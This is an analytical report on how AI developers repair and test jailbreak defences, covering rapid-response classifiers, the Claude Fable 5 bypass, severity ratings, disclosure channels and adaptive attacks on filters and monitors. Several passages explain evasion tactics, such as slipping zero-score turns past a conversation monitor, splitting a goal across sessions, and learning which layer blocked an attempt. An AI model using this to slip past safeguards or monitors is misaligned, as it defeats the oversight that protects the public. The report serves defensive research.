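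Training the defender alongside the attacker, known as self-play, may help because a tactic stops working once the defender has learned to resist it. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training only the defender on fixed attacks.

Self-play also lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of general instruction-following from 36.9 to 21.0. Mixing ordinary examples into the training raised the score to 38.1 but reversed part of the safety gain, with the success rate of one set of disguised attacks rising from 27.2% to 37.2%.

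Another option is to train the defender against a stronger attacker. In the Microsoft study, replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced the success rate of disguised harmful prompts from 31.7% to 21.2%. It also reduced the share of disguised harmless prompts that the defender answered, from 95.6% to 88.8%.

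## The case for repeated rounds of attack and repair

Nobody has built a defence that stops every attack. OpenAI expects its most capable models to have some universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust is probably impossible. The safety of a deployed system therefore depends partly on how quickly its developer finds and fixes each bypass and on whether each fix makes the next bypass harder to find.

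### A simple model of exposure

Suppose attackers find new bypasses at a rate of *r* per day, so that after each repair the system holds for 1/*r* days on average. The next bypass then stays open for *T* days, until the developer has detected and repaired it. One full cycle lasts *T* + 1/*r* days, and the system is open for *T* of them:

$$\text{exposure} = \frac{T}{T + 1/r}.$$

If attackers find a bypass after 60 days and the developer takes 19 days to close it, the system is exposed for 19 of every 79 days, or 24% of the time. With a three-day repair, exposure falls to 3/63, or about 5%. Exposure depends only on the product *rT*, where *r* is the rate at which attackers find bypasses and *T* is the repair time, so halving either one would cut the 24% to about 14%.

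The formula assumes that only one bypass is open at a time. If attackers keep searching while one is open, and each bypass closes *T* days after its discovery, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is $1 - e^{-rT}$. That chance is 27% for the 19-day repair and still about 5% for the three-day one, so the assumption matters little when repairs are fast.

More importantly, *T* starts when an attacker finds the bypass, not when the developer learns of it. An attacker who tells nobody may use a bypass for months. If detection takes 90 days and repair takes three, exposure is 93/153, or 61%, and a faster repair would hardly change it.

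The formula also assumes that every repair is complete, opens no new gap and leaves *r* unchanged. It weights every day of exposure equally, whether the bypass yields a rude joke or working malware.

### Multiplying a few observed attacks

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, ran what seems to be the first direct test of fast repair. They put three chat models behind Llama Guard 2, an open input classifier, and attacked them with six jailbreak strategies. The best of their five repair methods works as follows:

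1. The defender observes one successful attack for each strategy.
2. A language model summarises the strategy and writes about 1,000 similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The defender fine-tunes the classifier on these attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The defender resets the classifier's threshold so that, on the training data, the system refuses no more harmless prompts than before.

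The team then tested the repaired system on new requests, using both the strategies it had observed and altered versions it hadn't. On average, the success rate fell by 99.6% for the observed strategies and by 93.6% for the altered ones. At those rates, an attack that used to succeed 500 times in 1,000 would now succeed about twice in its observed form and 32 times in an altered one.

Much of the benefit came from the second step. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the defender trained on many copies of the single observed attack, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on 1,000 generated attacks per strategy. A filter built from text patterns also worked well on the observed strategies, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones.

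Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. The generated attacks could also cause false positives. One that the paper lists as a failure is a request for instructions on building a device to warn the neighbours in an emergency. If the defender labels such a request as an attack, the classifier learns to block harmless requests.

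Only one of the six strategies, Crescendo, escalates gradually over a conversation, so the averages are weak evidence about gradual attacks. The altered version of Crescendo keeps the same escalation but encodes the user's messages, so it tests whether the classifier recognises encoded messages, not whether it recognises an escalation that takes a different course. The generated conversations are also somewhat artificial, because one model writes both sides and the assistant's replies don't come from the model under attack. If a conversation is too long for Llama Guard 2, the software cuts out the middle, where much of a gradual escalation would take place.

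Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a jailbreak after it succeeds. The study therefore measures how well a repair works, but not how long detection takes. The attackers also didn't know how the defender would respond, and the team warns that attackers who knew might design their attacks to evade that response.

The team thinks rapid response suits some threats better than others. A repair on the third day prevents most of the harm if an attacker needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model, but it comes too late if the attacker needs only one answer. A multi-turn jailbreak can pose either kind of threat, because the number of messages needed to get an answer is unrelated to how much damage that answer can do.

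The repair of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed what a response to a reported bypass looks like in a commercial service.

### The Claude Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

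Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An Amazon spokesman told the Washington Examiner that governments often ask the company about security risks, but that it doesn't share the details of those discussions (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

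The bypass doesn't appear to have been a multi-turn jailbreak. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that the technique was essentially a three-word request to fix code, and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes it as rewording a security exercise into a repair job. The Amazon researchers may have sent more than one message, but neither account suggests that they had to build up to the request. Repairing a multi-turn bypass would take similar steps, but developers would also have to find the turn at which each recorded conversation went wrong.

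Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to the Miami Herald, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested and approved the new safeguards before the controls ended on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

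Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Some increase was probably unavoidable, because the attack looks almost the same as legitimate requests to fix code, which are among the most common requests the model receives. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocks altered versions of the attack. In the study by Peng and colleagues, altered attacks succeeded far more often than familiar ones, so the 99% block rate probably overstates the protection against someone who changes the wording.

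The suspension lasted 19 days, the longer of the two repair times in the exposure example. Nobody could exploit the bypass during that time because the model was offline, so the public had access to the unrepaired model for only about three days, from release to suspension. Anthropic's decision to take the service offline was expensive for its customers but safer for everyone else. The 19 days also include talks with the government, so the technical repair may have taken less time.

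### The dispute over how serious it was

Anthropic considers the bypass minor because an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable 5 that was not already available elsewhere. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code.

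Anthropic's explanation relies on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small error is unlikely to let a dangerous one through. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous output, and a universal one produces a whole class of them. Anthropic says the Amazon technique falls within the margin and produced routine defensive work.

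Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Kahn, she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Techzine also calls the bypass minor at most, though it admits knowing few of the specifics.

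The government's view is less clear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on 1 July that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he did not say how dangerous the bypass had been. Anthropic says testers at CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, thought even the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the outputs in the Amazon report, but weaker evidence about the technique. Even if Haiku 4.5 can reproduce a finding, Fable 5 might have gone further on harder software. Anthropic could address this by reporting what the bypass yielded on vulnerabilities that only its strongest models can find. It says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to the Mythos models, but it hasn't published such a test.

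The demonstration code also counts against the claim that this was routine work. In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which it expects Fable 5 to block, and puts only finding easily found vulnerabilities in the low-risk group. So one of the outputs arguably belonged to a category the classifiers were supposed to block. Even so, if eight other models could write the same code, the practical harm was small, and on the public evidence Anthropic and Moussouris have the better case.

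### Rating a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic published a draft scale with the redeployment, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The comparison of the two draws on Anthropic's post and, for the Forum's framework, on Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

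| | Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of task it covers | Breadth | Capability scope |
| How much effort it takes to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can find it | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Result | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

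Anthropic's scale and the Forum's are so similar that Tom's Hardware suspects Anthropic was involved in both, though it has no confirmation. Both cover only cybersecurity and add up the scores on the four factors, and in both, capability gain matters most. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, regardless of the other factors. On the Forum's scale, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other factors.

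A jailbreak's severity rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. The same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

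On Anthropic's evidence, the Fable 5 bypass would also rate zero for capability gain. That would make it a CJS-0, the lowest band, even though almost anyone could have used it and the government took two models off the market over it. With a shared scale, officials could still have disputed the zero, but both sides would have known what they were arguing about.

Jailbreaks are rated against existing tools, which include other companies' poorly protected models, so a careless competitor lowers the rating of everyone else's jailbreaks. This is reasonable as a measure of added risk, but ratings could fall across the industry while attackers become more capable.

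The effort factor matters most for multi-turn attacks. Anthropic scores a jailbreak low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and high if it works on the first or second attempt. A jailbreak that requires a person to steer a conversation through ten careful turns would therefore score low. If someone automates that conversation, the program supplies the skill and the score should rise, so a rating that assumes a human attacker may soon be out of date.

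Anthropic's staff may raise the calculated severity level, for instance when no repair is likely soon or when several jailbreaks combine into something worse, but they may not lower it. This makes it harder to play down a finding, though Anthropic still assigns the four scores itself. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

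The Forum advises against relying on its version for now and is taking comments until 21 December. Kumari's *Explained* notes that the Forum still has to test it on different jailbreaks, and that it is meant to help developers decide what to fix first. A third scheme, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, counts how many models and vendors a technique affects. The other two have no separate factor for this, although a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models needs ten repairs.

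### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can't rate or repair a bypass that nobody reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers often have nowhere safe to report one. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

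In their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies run bug bounties covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their findings by criteria that participants can't see. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

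After the June suspension, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, tell other affected companies about it, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. However, the channel pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of that one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in openness to outside pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are at least as dangerous but have a more restrictive programme.

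Companies have reason to want secrecy, because other people will use a working jailbreak if a researcher publishes it before the repair. But an agreement that never expires prevents a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness, and for that company *T* keeps growing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and allow reports to governments and other affected developers. They also want public grading criteria, an independent appeal, and programmes that stay open all year.

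Some researchers already refuse to sign, and a bypass that nobody reports to the developer may still reach other people. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a study in which Open Measures, a threat intelligence firm, found that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. A developer that watches these platforms might learn of a bypass sooner, though probably not before its first users do.

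Google says it has no jailbreak programme because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support this claim for attacks that an input classifier can recognise, but give less reason to expect a quick fix for attacks that escalate through messages that each look ordinary.

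For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would accept and grade reports, notify every affected company at once, and hold back publication while the companies work on repairs. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also have a private agreement to share information, which the Forum's *Publications* page dates to March 2025, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much the members use it.

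The clearinghouse would also publish how long each company takes to repair a jailbreak. Outsiders would then know part of *T*, which they now mostly have to guess. The published repair time wouldn't include the time before anyone reported the jailbreak, which no reporting system can measure directly.

### Whether repair only chases attackers

A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect no progress, because each time the developer closes a reported attack, the attacker changes it. Whether the sceptic is right depends on how many different bypasses exist and how many of them one repair closes.

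Suppose a system has ten kinds of bypass and attackers find each kind once every 600 days on average, so they find a new one every 60 days. Repairing five kinds doubles the average wait to 120 days. If the system instead has 1,000 kinds, each correspondingly harder to find, five repairs leave 995 and the wait stays at about 60 days, so the repairs barely help. But if each repair closes 100 related kinds, five repairs leave 500 and the wait again doubles.

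The record of fixed defences supports the sceptic. Peng and colleagues point out that attackers publicly broke several language-model defences within hours of their release, and that a decade of work on image classifiers brought little progress against deliberate manipulation. This is good evidence that *r* never reaches zero, but weaker evidence that *r* cannot fall, because most of those defences were single proposals that nobody kept repairing.

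The researchers' own experiment gives some reason for optimism, since a repair based on one example also stopped most of the altered attacks. But they chose the alterations in advance. An attacker who could probe the repaired classifier might have found more effective ones.

FAR.AI's test of four leading models in July 2026 suggests that developers can at least make attacks much harder. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject.

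| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Companies can evidently block known attacks, since two of them had blocked all the combinations that FAR.AI tried. But the test covers only public techniques, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention another universal jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also compares different companies at one moment, so it doesn't show that successive repairs made jailbreaking harder. The two stronger models may have started out with better defences.

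There is less evidence on successive rounds. Anthropic replaced separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which blocked two broad kinds of attack, and red-teamers then found fewer vulnerabilities per query, though the counts were small. When MTSA trained attacker and target in alternation, the attacker succeeded less often after each round, but most of the drop came in the first. Neither study held the attackers' skill and budget constant while measuring how long each new bypass took to find. That measurement would show whether *r* is falling, and a company with a permanent bounty could collect it routinely.

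Repairs that do work can still accumulate costs. A bypass every 60 days means about six repairs a year. If each repair added a separate filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, then after three years the system would block

$$1 - 0.999^{18} \approx 1.8\%$$

of them. Peng and colleagues avoid this by retraining one classifier on all the attacks and resetting its threshold, but a classifier with a fixed allowance of false positives may then miss more attacks as the list grows. A developer can sometimes remove an old filter once a newer one covers the same attacks. To do so safely, it has to keep the old attacks and run them again after every change.

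## Which defences hold against attackers who adapt

Rerunning old attacks shows whether earlier fixes still work, but it reveals little about how the new version would hold up against an attacker who has studied it. Testing a defence against such an attacker takes more work, and the best-known tests so far include hardly any real conversations.

### What makes a test adaptive

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, can change strategy in response to it, and has a stated budget of turns, queries or money.

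The decaying sum adds each turn's risk score to 0.8 times the previous total and flags any total above 1. If the crossword reader needs four hints that each score 0.4, asking for them in a row brings the total to 0.40, 0.72, 0.98 and 1.18, so the monitor flags the fourth. A developer who tested the monitor on a hundred recordings of such conversations would measure a detection rate of 100%. But a reader who knows the rule can ask a harmless question that scores 0 between hints. The total then peaks at 0.92, and the reader gets all four hints in seven turns without being flagged.

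A reader who didn't know the rule might never think of this, and the questions in a recorded conversation are fixed. The number of turns also matters. No order of questions works within five turns, so a tester who stopped there would call the monitor secure.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most likely to work from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search run by a language model, and human red-teaming.

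The table gives the success rate of an automated attack on each defence. The underlying model is Gemini 2.5 Pro for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the filters.

| Kind of defence | Against jailbreaks | Against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | RPO 98% | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95% |
| Further training | Circuit breakers 100% | StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
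| Separate filter | none tested | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secret check | none tested | MELON 89%, Data Sentinel beaten in every case |

Nine of the 11 percentages in the table are 90% or higher, but only two of the 12 defences target jailbreaks. The other ten target prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads. The results for filters apply only partly to moderation classifiers. A planted instruction can look like an ordinary note, but a jailbreaker has to get a prohibited answer past an output classifier in some form.

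None of the attacks was a conversation. The automated attackers used the results of earlier queries to improve later ones, but each attempt was a complete text that had to succeed by itself. The study therefore shows how adaptation can weaken a defence, but not whether extra turns would weaken it further.

GPT-5 Mini provides the clearest comparison of static and adaptive testing. A standard injection template never succeeded against it, with or without any of seven added defences, so a static test alone would make the model seem secure without them. The evolutionary search, with up to 800 queries, succeeded in 75% of cases without an added defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

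Nasr and colleagues also measured how much knowing about MELON helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. With Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of MELON and 76% without any information about it, so keeping the design secret would have reduced successful attacks but still let most through.

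Over 500 people also took part in a prompt injection competition with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The organisers didn't tell participants which defences they faced, or whether they faced any, so by the definition above the participants were only partly adaptive.

In the two jailbreak tests, against RPO and circuit breakers, the reinforcement-learning attacker's score depended partly on the probability the model assigned to the harmful text. Someone who has downloaded the model can see those probabilities, but an ordinary user of a chat service can't. This may help explain why the attacker succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers, while Scale AI's red-teamers, who could hold whole conversations, succeeded about 52% of the time. The two studies also judged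 success differently.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much it costs to beat. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker with a rented cluster can break it within a day. That is the right standard for a model anyone can download. But the operator of a hosted service may notice hundreds of strange queries and close the account, so the attacker's costs are part of the protection, though how large a part is uncertain. In Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the notes to a podcast interview, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI calls account bans weak because resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit.

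### From many queries to many turns

A defence that withstands many separate attempts can still fail against an attack spread over a conversation. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares several defences that work at run time, without retraining the model. A system prompt and a method that steers the model's activations towards refusal both held up reasonably well against an attacker who could try many versions of a single message. Neither did well against Crescendo and ActorAttack, which escalate over a dialogue. With the adapters, which adjust the model's weights or activations, the share of multi-turn attacks stopped rose by about 15 percentage points in one version and 30 in another.

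The results of Nasr and colleagues therefore can't replace a multi-turn test. Cisco's tests support this, since models ranked differently on single prompts than in conversations.

For a decade, Gleave mostly expected the problem to stay unsolved, but he now believes that defenders have the advantage when an attacker needs detailed help over many turns. The model has to understand the harmful goal and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it. This seems right for an attacker who wants help with a whole project. It is less convincing for one who needs a single short answer, as the crossword reader did, because a monitor then has very little to detect. Gleave also points out that long conversations make defence harder in some ways, because they are unlike the short ones in a model's safety training, and covering the possible conversations with training attacks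 gets exponentially harder as they grow.

### How FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks

Nasr and colleagues disregarded cost, whereas FAR.AI made it the main result of its leaderboard. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 building blocks, including 23 core strategies for presenting a request. The blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

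Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team filtered them in three stages, separately for each model and subject:

1. Each attack faces eight harmful requests and continues if it succeeds on at least half.
2. The survivors face 24 new requests, with the same threshold.
3. Those that remain face all 72 requests in the subject. An attack that succeeds on at least 75% counts as a universal jailbreak.

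The subjects were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The last column below gives the estimated cost of finding one reliable jailbreak, from the cheapest subject to the most expensive. It excludes subjects where the team found none.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $102–$206 |
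| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal in at least one subject, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any model, so a red-teamer who did might have found more. But expert and random attacks succeeded in much the same places, which suggests that developers can at least use a low-effort random search to decide where to look.

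FAR.AI's headline costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it works. The costs in the table are modelled for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. They also discount near-duplicates. The choice of measure can matter a lot; for example, cyber jailbreaks cost an average of only $24 on Grok, but cyber is the most expensive subject in the modelled estimate.

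In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every subject. The technical report doesn't support this, because an attack had to succeed in only one subject to count, and none counted in biology.

Newer models weren't always safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, down from ten in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more in every other subject. The previous Claude and GPT models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, already had no universal jailbreaks.

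### The minimal standard

Alongside the results, Timm and colleagues proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets Version 1.0 if no known or easily found combination of these techniques can reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Failing shows that a developer hasn't adopted protections that its competitors already run. Timm and colleagues stress that passing shows much less, because the standard leaves out other subjects and whole classes of attack.

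This definition seems a useful minimum, but it has two weaknesses. Developers can train against a published list of techniques, which is presumably one reason FAR.AI withheld some attacks. The definition also sets no limit on over-refusal, so a model could pass by refusing every question about chemistry. Safeguards already affect ordinary users. Gleave says that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service handed the question to a less capable model.

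### Why finding none doesn't prove there are none

If a share *p* of all possible attacks were universal, the chance of drawing none in 1,000 random tries would be

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

For *p* = 0.3%, this is about 5%. The random search therefore gives reasonable confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such combinations work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so many working attacks could exist without the search finding one.

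FAR.AI's figure of more than $14,200 for these models comes from similar reasoning. It is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak by this method. The figure is the same for both models in all five subjects and for Grok in biology, so it can't show that one of these safeguards is stronger than another. A different method might cost far less, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave already know of a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

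Errors in judging also hide some jailbreaks. FAR.AI used three automated graders, which checked whether a reply complied, whether it addressed the request and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. All three had to agree. Compared with human labels, they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If those rates held for every attack, one that truly worked on 90% of requests would score

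$$0.90 \times 0.764 + 0.10 \times 0.023 \approx 69\%$$

and wouldn't count as universal. In biology, the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a perfect attack would score about 67%.

This might partly explain why no attack counted as universal in biology on any of the four models. It can't be the whole explanation, since ten attacks reached the threshold on Grok 4.3, and the graders may miss fewer replies to strong attacks than to weak ones. Gleave's explanation, which could also be true, is that developers started with biology and have had more time to work on it.

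Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't change the comparison between models. That is fair when one model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks and another has none. But the sample used to check the graders contained no real jailbreaks of a Claude or GPT model, so the graders' miss rate is unknown for the two developers whose models scored zero.

The largest gap is that the attacks did not adapt to the model's replies. Each was a single message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that search against a live model, such as the UK AI Security Institute's boundary point jailbreaking. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models that came out best. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks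 to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. That is much longer than the few hours FAR.AI has needed for open-weight models, but a serious attacker could still spend that long.

Gray Swan (2026) launched a newer source of independent results, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December. Gray Swan also tests models for their developers, but it pays for the tracker's evaluations itself and publishes the results. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the evaluations showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. In the prompt injection tests, attackers given up to 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Stating the limit on attempts makes these figures easier to interpret, but they don't carry over to jailbreaks.

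### The hardest test for each kind of defence

The table lists a demanding published test for each main type of defence, including several from earlier sections. The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests use different requests, judges and definitions of success.

| Defence | Attacker | Turns | Budget | Result | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt (RPO) | Model trained against it | One | 32 sessions of five tries per request | 98% success | — |
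| Circuit breakers | Model trained against them | One | 32 sessions of five tries per request | 100% success | — |
| Multi-turn training (MTSA) | Model trained alongside the target | Up to five | — | Success on 24% of targets | 23–25% of safe prompts refused |
| Prompt-injection filters | Search that used the filter's score | One | 800 queries | 49–99% success | 0–39 points fewer tasks completed |
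| Conversation monitor (THRD) | Existing automated attack | Several | — | 2–4% success | 12–19% of safe prompts refused |
| Anthropic's two-stage cascade | Experts with automated tools | — | — | Universal jailbreaks found | 0.036% of traffic blocked |
| Anthropic's probe and classifier | Paid red-teamers | No limit | 198,000 queries | One high-risk vulnerability | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| GPT-6 Astra's full safeguards | Four private firms | — | — | No jailbreak met OpenAI's severity criteria | 4.7% of benign biology requests refused |
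| Safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Fixed attacks | One, or one plus a follow-up | 1,500 attacks | No universal jailbreak | — |
| Linking of sessions | — | — | — | — | — |

The conversation monitor's low attack success rate is partly due to how it was tested. Ma and colleagues ran X-Teaming by its original protocol and Tempest, a general search that explores five branches at a time. Neither multi-turn attack was designed to exploit THRD's scoring. RPO and circuit breakers were tested against an attacking model that had been given the methods section of each defence's paper. THRD's rate would probably rise under the same test, though nobody knows by how much.

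MTSA was tested against an attacker that learned from it, so its 24% attack success rate is more informative than a lower rate against a fixed attack. But that attacker had only five turns and improved little after the first round.

Anthropic's probe and classifier have come closest to being fully tested. Human attackers could use as many turns as they liked, and false positives were measured on real traffic, but there is no breakdown by number of turns.

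### What another layer adds

Most of the better-defended systems combine several layers. Suppose two layers miss shares *a* and *b* of attacks. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If each of two layers misses 5% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. This rises to about 2.6% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 5% if the correlation is 1, in which case the second layer adds nothing. A developer who multiplies the two miss rates without measuring the correlation could underestimate the share of attacks that get through by a factor of ten or more.

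Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when several filters ran together, and conclude that adding filters doesn't solve the problem. Their evidence is strongest for similar filters. Three of the four they tested are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks, so they probably miss many of the same attacks. Combining defences that work differently might do better. The team acknowledges that even similar filters can stop casual attackers.

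Gleave warns that probes make layers of defence more alike, because a probe reads the same activations that the model's own refusals depend on. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe complemented a separate classifier better than a second classifier did. This is compatible with Gleave's warning, which is about the probe's overlap with the model under attack, not with a separate classifier. An attack that changes how the model represents a request could disable both the refusal and the probe, leaving only the separate classifier.

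If Gleave could have only one layer of defence, he would make the model reason before it answers and have a monitor read the whole transcript, because a jailbroken model still tends to write out what it is about to do. His second choice is to train the model to reason about whether to refuse. Both are sensible choices, but they work less well if an attacker can get the model to answer without revealing its purpose in its reasoning.

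Layers of defence can fail together against multi-turn attacks when they all examine only one session at a time. If an attacker splits a goal over ten sessions and every part looks harmless, an input filter, a probe and an exchange classifier will all miss it. Adding a fourth layer with the same limit won't help, even if it is a very different kind of model.

Correlations measured on recorded attacks may also understate how often layers fail together, because an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that every layer misses. Feedback makes this search easier. With two independent layers that each miss 5% of attacks, an attacker trying things at random needs about 400 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked each attempt, and the attacker can work out how to get past each layer separately, the average drops to about 20 attempts per layer, or 40 in total. A service should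 therefore give the same response whichever layer acted. Testers should still have this information, as the four firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra did, so that the test is at least as hard on the defence as a well-informed attacker would be.

### A test for a new multi-turn defence

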